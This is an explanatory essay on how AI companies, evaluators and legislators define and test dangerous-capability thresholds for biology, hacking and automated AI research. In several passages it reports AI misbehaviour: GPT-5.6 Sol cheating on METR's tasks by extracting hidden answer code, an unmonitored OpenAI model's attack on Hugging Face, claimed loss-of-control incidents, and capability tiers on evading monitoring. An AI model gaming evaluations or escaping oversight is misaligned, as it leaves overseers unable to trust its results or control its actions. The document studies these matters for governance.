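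Even a full report may not allow outsiders to repeat a test, because the company may have used a private version of the model or private questions. Some details could also help an attacker. Under STREAM, the company leaves these out and shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers have to trust that body on those points. The standard also covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly while using a poor test. Outsiders can still apply the standard without a company's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares it with three company reports published before it existed.

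### One risk limit, several capability thresholds

In another version of the middle position, companies share a limit on risk but their capability thresholds can vary. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies first decide how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. The companies would then build a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to the harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. For now, companies would still base most decisions on capability thresholds.

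Other industries already use risk limits. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in measuring different dangers in the same units. A company that sets its biology and hacking thresholds separately may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

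The following case, with invented figures, shows how one limit can give several capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the expected number of successful biological attacks per year. Let R be this limit, n the number of attempts each year, and Δp the amount by which the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. The limit requires

n × Δp ≤ R, so Δp ≤ R / n

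If novices make 100 attempts a year, the model may add at most 1 in 1,000,000 to the chance of success per attempt. If trained specialists make one attempt a year, it may add up to 1 in 10,000.

No trial could measure such small probabilities directly. Even if 30,000 people all failed, the result would be compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 10,000. The risk model therefore has to connect the limit to something that succeeds more often, such as a laboratory procedure. Suppose the AI model helps only with the laboratory work, and the chance of getting through every other step, from obtaining materials to releasing the weapon, is 1 in 50,000 for a novice and 1 in 1,000 for a specialist. Dividing the permitted Δp by each chance gives the largest acceptable rise in laboratory success for that group.

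| | Novices | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 1 |
| Largest permitted Δp | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all other steps succeed | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Largest permitted rise in laboratory success | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

A company and an institute could accept the same risk limit and still use different capability thresholds, because one is worried about novices and the other about specialists. But each threshold keeps the risk within the limit only if the model helps just one group. A model that reached both thresholds would add a risk of 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. The limit doesn't determine how to divide the permitted risk between the groups, so someone would have to decide, for instance by halving both thresholds. The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful. If specialists could kill many more people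 than novices, a limit on expected deaths would require a lower threshold for specialists.

An institute and a regulator could share a risk limit and still use different cutoffs, because they may require different levels of certainty before acting.

Companies don't yet derive their thresholds this precisely. A later report by the Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks that typically use two thresholds in sequence. If a model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm, the company judges whether its safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or continue training. The company also considers how well society could withstand an attack, which makes this second threshold closer to a risk threshold, but the forum says estimates of AI risk are still mostly qualitative.

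### When one test cannot serve everyone

Users who need different tests may have no common data. The previous section described some auditors who need unrestricted access to a model and others who have to look like ordinary customers. No statistical adjustment can convert the results of one kind of audit into those of the other. Similarly, a trial with novices provides no data on specialists.

The unemployment survey avoids this problem by asking the questions that all six measures require. AI evaluators could sometimes do the same. In the earlier example, novices succeeded 5 percent of the time with the internet tools of 2023, 15 percent with today's public models and 18 percent with a new model. A trial with all three groups would give the institute and the company the baseline each needs.

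But they would need trials of very different sizes. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, the usual formula gives about 90 people in each group for the institute, which needs to distinguish 5 percent from 18. It gives about 2,400 in each group for the company, which needs to distinguish 15 percent from 18. The institute might wait much longer for its answer if it shared the company's trial, and the institute's trial would probably be too small to be useful to the company.

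Defenders of common measurement can reply that users don't have to share everything. They could agree on a core of tasks and grading rules, as government institutes do when they test a model jointly, and add their own tests for other purposes. Where tests have to differ, a common reporting format would still show readers how they differ. That would keep readers from mistaking two measurements for one, but it would be much less useful than a shared test because it wouldn't give them numbers they could compare.

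### When readers see only the headline

Publishing several measures may make little difference if most people notice only one. The official unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in both May 2025 and May 2026, but over that year U-6 rose from 7.8 to 8.1 percent and U-1 rose from 1.5 to 1.8 percent. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that the headline numbers for May 2026 concealed continuing weakness in the job market. The changes in U-6 and U-1 are small but consistent with that argument, and someone who followed only the official rate would have missed them.

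The official unemployment rate may be good enough for some judgements. In December 2026, for example, an economist at the rating agency Fitch told the Los Angeles Times that inflation, not the labour market, was the risk, and pointed to the 4 percent unemployment rate. On the same day, Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reported that this number had dropped 8 percent in a month. The government counts these workers as employed, so they affect U-6 but not the unemployed total in U-3. Both figures were in the same release, so critics of the official rate could make their case without collecting new data.

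An AI company's headline result may be less reliable because the company chooses it and, unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics, has a stake in it. The company could emphasise a reassuring result for novices and put a worrying one for specialists in an appendix. An independent body could choose the headline figure in advance, and companies could state the threshold with every verdict, as in "below our limit for novices, tested without safeguards". Journalists may still shorten this to "safe", so whoever chooses the headline will have some of the influence a shared definition would have had, even if all the other results are public.

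### When the risk is poorly known

The thresholds in the worked case depend heavily on the estimated number of attempts. The acceptable rise in laboratory success is 50 percentage points if novices make 10 attempts a year, but only 0.5 points if they make 1,000. Estimates of the other steps matter just as much. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can base limits on empirical data and well-understood failures, while AI developers lack historical data and may face unprecedented failures.

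Koessler and colleagues recognise this difficulty, so they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Their defenders can add that setting a capability threshold directly doesn't avoid the uncertainty. A company that allows a 5-point rise in novices' success is accepting an unstated level of risk, which depends on how many people will try. Koessler and colleagues also find that companies mostly consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and pay less attention to how likely the harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, for example when few attackers would have access to the model.

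Writing the numbers down makes them easier to criticise, but also gives companies another way to get the answer they want. A company that assumes 10 attempts instead of 100 can raise its capability threshold tenfold without changing any tests. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. The same reasoning applies to the estimates behind those limits. If a regulator fixed the assumed number of attempts for everyone, companies could still choose different tests and safeguards, but they could no longer loosen their thresholds by assuming fewer attempts.

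## How AI companies' and legislators' thresholds differ

Supporters of a shared definition can argue that AI companies already have one for biology. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared six members' safety frameworks and found that they used slight variations on one threshold. Each company asked whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological weapons, compared with the other resources available to them. The forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes it as an emerging consensus.

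The forum found that the companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled attackers, although several also had thresholds for help to experts. It warned that information alone might not be enough for an attack, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

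### Six versions of the biology threshold

The table breaks down the companies' wording as of May 2025, taking from each framework the level closest to the consensus.

| Company | Who gets the help | Baseline | Amount of help | What the person can then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift" | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
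| Anthropic | Someone with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly assist" | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon |
| Google | Someone with few resources | None named | "Significantly assist" | Cause a mass-casualty event much more easily |
| Meta | A small cell with low or moderate skill | Tools currently available | Enough to succeed | Consistently carry out complex laboratory work |
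| Microsoft | A low-skilled attacker | None named | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Create a known threat |

The six companies don't all assume the same kind of attacker. Google's threshold concerns someone with few resources and doesn't mention skill, so it could cover a trained virologist working alone on a small budget. Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise. A model that showed trained people how to work cheaply might therefore cross Google's threshold but not Anthropic's.

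The word "novice" is also ambiguous. OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, whereas Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled attacker is someone with a STEM education. Microsoft puts meaningful help for medium-skilled attackers at its High level and help for low-skilled ones at its Critical level. It isn't obvious which level matches the consensus.

Only Amazon and Meta required reliable results. If a model raises a novice group's chance of making a weapon from 1 percent to 10 percent, the group still fails nine times out of ten, so Amazon could reasonably say that the group cannot produce one reliably. OpenAI could call the same increase meaningful. The difference matters more when many groups try. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10 percent to 65 percent. A reliability requirement makes sense for judging what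 one attacker can count on, but it may lead a company to overlook a large increase in the danger to the public.

None of the companies specified the amount of help numerically. They wrote "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge what these words mean, which makes the results hard to compare.

The companies had not agreed on what evidence would show that a model had crossed a threshold either. The forum recommends testing whether a model helps with the main obstacles to an attack, such as acquiring materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and releasing the weapon, but says it is unclear which combination of results would show that the model had crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group weighs test scores with all the other available evidence and makes a recommendation, which the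 company's leaders can reject. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

### One model measured against different baselines

Changing the baseline can reverse a verdict even if everyone accepts the same data. In this invented example, novices complete a laboratory exercise 5 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with the online resources of 2023, and 15 percent with models that anyone can use for free today. A company then tests a new model, and novices using it also succeed 15 percent of the time.

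| Baseline | Company using it in May 2025 | Measured rise | Does the help count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI | 10 points | Yes, if 10 points is "meaningful" |
| Online resources of 2023 | Anthropic | 5 points | Only if 5 points is "significant" |
| Tools available today | Amazon, Meta | 0 points | No |
| None named | Google, Microsoft | Unknown | It depends on what the company compares |

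Anthropic's verdict would also depend on what counts as an online resource. People could already use chatbots in 2023, and counting them would raise the baseline and so reduce the measured increase.

These verdicts don't conflict, because OpenAI's comparison measures how much AI in general has added since 2021, while Amazon's measures how much this one model adds now.

OpenAI has kept its baseline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with frontier AI laws, repeats the 2021 comparison word for word. Anthropic has changed its thresholds more. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

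Anthropic's current biology thresholds are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. The 2025 version covered help with obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon, so help with production alone could have been enough. Read literally, the newer wording requires help through to deployment. The definition in the notes has no baseline year and doesn't cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

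*CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1. Part of the evidence in the notes is that the model gives specific information that saves even experts a lot of time. This finding matters, but the threshold concerns people with basic training. A model that halves the time an expert needs might still not enable a beginner to do the work.

The change to CB-2 may matter more. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier description focused on models that could help moderately resourced teams that already had experts. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording gives evaluators a more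 definite standard. But a model could help a team a great deal and still not meet the threshold because it couldn't replace such specialists.

Whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 model crossed CB-2 could depend on how one interprets the threshold. In the model's June 2026 system card, the company wrote that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. That finding nearly shows that the model did cross the threshold if CB-2 concerns help to expert teams, but the company's judgment is easier to understand if it concerns replacing the world's best specialists.

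### Risk creep and fixed baselines

The forum sees one advantage in a fixed baseline year, which is that it prevents a "shifting goalpost". With a moving baseline, companies could miss a gradual accumulation of danger, sometimes called risk creep, as in the earlier example of five models that each added 3 points.

But the forum also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes, and it leaves the choice of baseline open. Evaluators will find it increasingly hard to recreate the conditions of 2021. They would have to keep the comparison group away from chatbots and from search engines that now answer questions with AI. They could not remove what participants had already learned from those tools.

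A fixed baseline also becomes less informative once every new model exceeds it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The framework has no higher level for help to novices. A model that raised their success rate from 5 to 15 percent and one that raised it from 5 to 80 percent could both be rated High, although the second would be far more dangerous. OpenAI would still have to consider that difference when judging whether its safeguards were adequate.

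A company could avoid both problems by reporting two comparisons, one with a fixed year and one with the tools available at release. It would then need rules for what to do when the two disagreed. For example, it could require safeguards for any model well above the 2021 baseline, but delay a release only if the model also gave attackers help that existing tools didn't.

### Clauses about rivals

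OpenAI's policy says it may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) described this as OpenAI being willing to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause doesn't change the capability thresholds, so OpenAI would still have to classify its own model as High or Critical.

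OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In the baseline example, this could lead OpenAI and Amazon to a similar result. Under Amazon's baseline, a model that helps no more than today's free tools doesn't reach the threshold. OpenAI would measure the model's help against a 2021 baseline but might then relax its safeguards because the free models already exist. The main difference for outsiders is that OpenAI has promised to announce such a decision, whereas a company with a moving baseline could decide that a model falls below the threshold without anyone noticing that the baseline had risen.

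The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than a rival protects the public less than it may appear to. Suppose three companies with this requirement each block 95 percent of attempted misuse, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50 percent. The first three could all drop to 60 percent, letting through 40 percent of attempts instead of 5 percent, and still be more protective than the fourth.

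The condition about overall risk should limit this. But each company could argue that attackers would use the fourth company's model anyway, which might be true of many attackers. That argument would fail once the fourth company withdrew its model or improved its safeguards, but OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for the others to restore theirs.

Anthropic's policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In February 2026 Semafor reported that version 3.0 had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the argument for a common threshold with a common action, because companies with careful definitions of danger still make part of their response depend on what their rivals do.

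### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking describe what a model can do by itself, so applying them doesn't require a comparison with novices in some earlier year. A model reaches Critical if, without much human direction, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits), or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

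In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had. No earlier OpenAI model had received the designation, and the company had not treated any model as High for hacking until February.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

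Most of these tasks began with flaws that someone else had found, whereas the threshold requires a model to find new ones, so the expert-led assessments are closer to what the threshold describes. In one, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

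These results are impressive, but they don't show that Astra meets every part of the definition. A browser and an operating system are only two kinds of target, and OpenAI hasn't specified how many would count as "many". The threshold also requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement says only that Astra worked without a person guiding each step, which is a looser standard. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish safely, and it may have been right to act before it was certain. Still, another company could classify the model as High based on the same published results.

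OpenAI acted at two levels of certainty. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it began requiring extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It made the formal designation only after further testing. Its governance framework similarly describes treating some models as having crossed a threshold because the company could not show that they hadn't. Under the earlier calculation, missing a dangerous capability seemed so much worse than a false alarm that a modest probability was enough to justify action.

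The hacking threshold also has a less obvious moving baseline. A "hardened" browser in 2026 is one that defenders have protected well by 2026 standards. If AI tools help defenders remove most of its flaws by 2028, a model as capable as Astra may no longer be able to break into hardened systems. A model would then need more skill to meet the threshold, even though the wording hadn't changed. This may be sensible for a company that wants to know about present danger, but it makes the threshold less useful to a government institute that wants to compare models across years, unless the institute keeps a copy of the old targets.

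### What OpenAI did after reaching Critical

Astra's "Critical" designation didn't prevent its release. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk. It limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. The designation applies to the underlying model rather than the ordinary product, which refuses more requests than the specialised-access version described in the test results.

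Whether the safeguards were good enough is harder to judge than whether Astra could break into a browser, because the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how unlikely it must be that someone gets past them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the chance could be much lower.

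*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic's post on the 2025 version, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. A shared capability threshold would not solve this problem, because two companies could agree that a model was Critical and still disagree about when it was safe to release.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would update the framework because it needed an approach that went beyond the existing policy. The two conditions it applied to Astra two weeks later repeated those of April 2025 almost word for word. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

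One reason for the revision was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only once a model reaches a threshold gives no protection if nobody realises the model is close to it.

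OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This threshold is unusual because it is based on a model rather than a dangerous task. OpenAI can apply it quickly, without first proving that a new model could attack a hardened system. Other companies would find it harder to adopt because they would need a way to compare their models with Sol.

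By November OpenAI was also attaching requirements to stages of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and allows no live internet access. Because some protections apply to every frontier model, a wrong capability estimate does less harm, and it is less urgent to agree on exactly where each threshold lies. OpenAI still needs definitions, because it has to judge whether the combined protections suit a model's abilities.

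### Thresholds for automated AI research

Definitions of AI's ability to do AI research differ even more, because each company measures how much AI speeds up its own progress. OpenAI's High level applies when a model's effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Another company couldn't adopt this definition unchanged, because it depends on the skills, tools and computing resources that OpenAI's researchers had in 2024. A rival that started with fewer of these might gain more from the same model.

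A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence, OpenAI looks for either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or several months in which AI cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

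Anthropic has used a lower multiple than OpenAI. Its threshold concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, wording that it clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, without significantly changing the substance. If a company took 20 weeks to produce a model generation in 2024 and now took 7, its progress would be almost three times as fast, which is more than a doubling but short of OpenAI's five-fold mark. The company might still reach OpenAI's Critical level if it had built an agent better than human scientists.

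Even this comparison assumes that both companies measure progress the same way, and they may not. A company could also produce models faster because it had bought more chips or hired more people, so to apply either threshold, it would have to estimate how quickly it would have progressed without AI. Nobody can observe that directly. OpenAI later proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, which might help determine how much progress occurred, but not what caused it.

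Requiring several months of sustained acceleration also delays the warning. If each generation takes four weeks, a company that waited four months to be sure would have produced about four new generations by then. OpenAI describes sustained acceleration as a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent as a leading one. An institute that studies long-term trends could reasonably prefer the lagging indicator because it is better evidence that research has sped up, but a company deciding whether to continue a training run needs the earlier, less certain warning.

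The required actions also differ, so two models with the same label may need quite different precautions depending on the danger. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating for research automation requires stronger security, so that outsiders cannot easily steal the model. A High rating for biology also requires safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate protections.

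### Severity limits in company policy and law

OpenAI also uses two definitions of severe harm, one in each of two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework sets out its own policy, and its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
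|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Models it covers | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training compute |
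| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | A risk category, with an approach still under development |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | An area for research, without a threshold | Part of the category for weapons |
| AI research by AI | A category of its own | Part of loss of control |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe under the legal framework but not under OpenAI's own definition, unless it also did enormous economic damage. A computer attack that caused $10 billion in damage would also meet only the legal definition. The legal threshold of 50 deaths applies to a single incident. If criminals used a model in 40 separate attacks that killed two people each, 80 people would die, but no attack would come near the threshold.

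OpenAI says it has two definitions because it intends its own framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change as its practices change, so it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". This fairly directly supports fitting definitions to purposes. A company that wants to focus on the worst disasters can choose a high threshold, while a legislature has reason to care about an attack that kills 60 people.

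The difference in purpose also affects which dangers the frameworks cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025 because the risks didn't fit its criteria, which include harm to thousands of people. Fortune reported that the company would deal with them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Manipulation returned as a category in the legal framework because the wider definition required OpenAI to address it. OpenAI lists influence operations and election interference among the risks there. But the company still thinks that monitoring after release is generally a better response than testing beforehand, and it has set no detailed capability levels for manipulation.

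For biology, the two frameworks have much more in common. The legal framework's Tier 2 repeats OpenAI's High threshold, including the novice with basic technical training and the tools of 2021, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. These capability thresholds are the same even though OpenAI's framework refers to "thousands" of deaths, at least 40 times the legal limit of 50.

If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the harm it was willing to accept, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, the much lower limit on harm would probably have required stricter thresholds. There may be a good reason it didn't make them stricter for biological weapons. A weapon that could kill thousands could also kill 50, so a model that enables novices to make one is worrying under either definition. But this reasoning is weaker for hacking, where attacks that cause $1 billion in damage are easier to carry out than attacks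 that cause hundreds of billions. Yet OpenAI's highest hacking tier is also the same as Critical, and its second tier closely resembles High.

OpenAI uses the same descriptions of biological ability for two purposes, even though it defines severe harm differently in each. This is evidence for part of the middle position. It is weaker evidence that different organisations could share descriptions, because one company wrote both documents and had a strong reason to avoid running two sets of tests.

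Legal definitions of loss of control may be harder to share. OpenAI's legal framework covers an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as well as independent conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Courts are used to deciding whether a person's conduct amounts to theft. The framework's capability tiers for the same risk refer instead to whether a model can complete long projects and evade monitoring. Evaluators can test these abilities before anything goes wrong, but OpenAI describes most of the tiers as exploratory.

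The two approaches could easily give different answers. An investigator looking for past misconduct would be more concerned about a model that took something without permission during a poorly secured test, even if it couldn't evade a competent monitor, than about one that could evade every monitor but never tried. The reverse would be true for a company deciding what to train next.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That total depends on what counts as an incident and how much control OpenAI must have lost in each one. A capability test of whether OpenAI's models could escape supervision wouldn't show how many times they had done so.

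## Whether different tests of one capability agree

If several tests of a capability give the same answer, companies, auditors and legislators can each use whichever is most convenient and still share a definition. If the answers differ, the tests may be measuring different properties under one name. Psychologists call agreement between different tests of the same trait convergent validity. Agreement is most convincing when the tests use different methods, since two written quizzes may agree only because some models are better at quizzes.

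### Ranking models and classifying them

Two tests can rank models in the same order but give different results about which are dangerous. Suppose four models score 20, 35, 50 and 65 percent on a biology quiz, and 4, 6, 9 and 15 percent of novices using those models, respectively, succeed in a laboratory trial. Both tests rank the models in the same order. But if the quiz threshold is the experts' average of 30 percent and the trial threshold is 10 percent, three models cross the quiz threshold and only one crosses the trial threshold.

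An evaluator could make the two lists match by lowering the trial threshold to 5 percent. That would be reasonable if both thresholds were arbitrary, but not if a regulator had chosen 10 percent because that level would lead to too many attacks. Two tests that rank models in opposite orders can still produce matching lists, for example if every model is far below both thresholds. But changing the thresholds does not change how either test ranks the models. Disagreement about ranking, if it is too large to be chance, is therefore better evidence than mismatched lists that two tests measure different properties.

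Researchers often report agreement as a correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no such relationship. Even a high correlation leaves many disagreements about thresholds. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution and each threshold is at the middle of its test's scores, the share of models that cross one threshold but not the other is

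arccos(ρ) / π

with the angle in radians. This comes to 20 percent of models at a correlation of 0.8, 10 percent at 0.95 and nearly 5 percent at 0.99. Most of these models are close to the thresholds, where people are most likely to argue about the classification.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a single test can give several answers. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

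P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

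| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same set of runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite's tasks take people from a few minutes to a full day. A horizon of several weeks therefore depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks. For example, if β is 0.6, a model that succeeds on 55 percent of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that succeeds on 90 percent has a horizon of about 310 hours.

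The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both, though a fair comparison would have to score their cheating the same way as Sol's.

An institute tracking progress would probably want METR's standard rule, so that it could compare Sol with earlier models. Under that rule, though, a model that cheats more may look less capable even if it could have done the work without cheating. A company that wants to know what Sol can do when it tries has a reason to discard the runs in which it cheated. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a run in which the model goes looking for the answer is arguably not an attempt at the task, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can do it. But discarding those runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks,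 and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

A security team might count cheating as success, because a model that gets into hidden files has shown a skill the team worries about. But 270 hours would be a misleading measure of that skill, because the model may find the answer quickly however long an honest solution would take. The team would learn more from a list of what the model broke into and how often. An auditor mainly needs a fixed rule that others can apply, but would also need to keep the prompts and task instructions the same, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

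METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol didn't even reach the lower High threshold for self-improvement, although OpenAI treated it as High for hacking and biology.

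METR and OpenAI therefore reached compatible conclusions without a reliable estimate of the model's time horizon. Their agreement is only weak evidence of convergent validity, because the other benchmark scores that METR used came from OpenAI. It also gives little reason to expect the two to agree about a model much closer to the threshold.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Small differences in method can affect test results even when a model doesn't cheat. In November 2024 the international network of government AI institutes presented its first joint testing exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a given text without inventing facts, and on performance in several languages. They warned that seemingly minor differences in method, and in how each team ran the model, could affect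 the results. In 2025 the network ran joint tests of AI agents, mainly to learn about the testing methods rather than to grade the models.

Two tests of the same capability can disagree because they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20 percent of runs. A team that allows one run per task would report 20 percent, while a team that allows ten and counts any success would report 89 percent if the runs were independent. Neither team has made a mistake. An ordinary customer may care more about the first try, while an attacker can often try again. If both teams publish the result of every run, readers can calculate either figure.

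If institutes agreed on all these settings and got nearly identical results, that would show that the test was reliable, meaning that different teams could repeat it and get similar results. It wouldn't show convergent validity, which requires different tests of the same capability to agree. If a quiz is a poor guide to what novices can do, ten institutes could give it the same way and all be misled.

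### A virology quiz and a laboratory trial

Two ways of testing biological capabilities give more sharply different results. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. The model did better than 94 percent of the virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties.

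The scoring makes this difference look larger. Test-takers have to identify every true statement in a list and get no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a question has five statements and each is judged independently. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 74 percent of the time gets the whole question right 22 percent of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 85 percent of the time gets it right 44 percent of the time. The model's score is twice as high, although its accuracy on each statement is only 11 percentage points higher.

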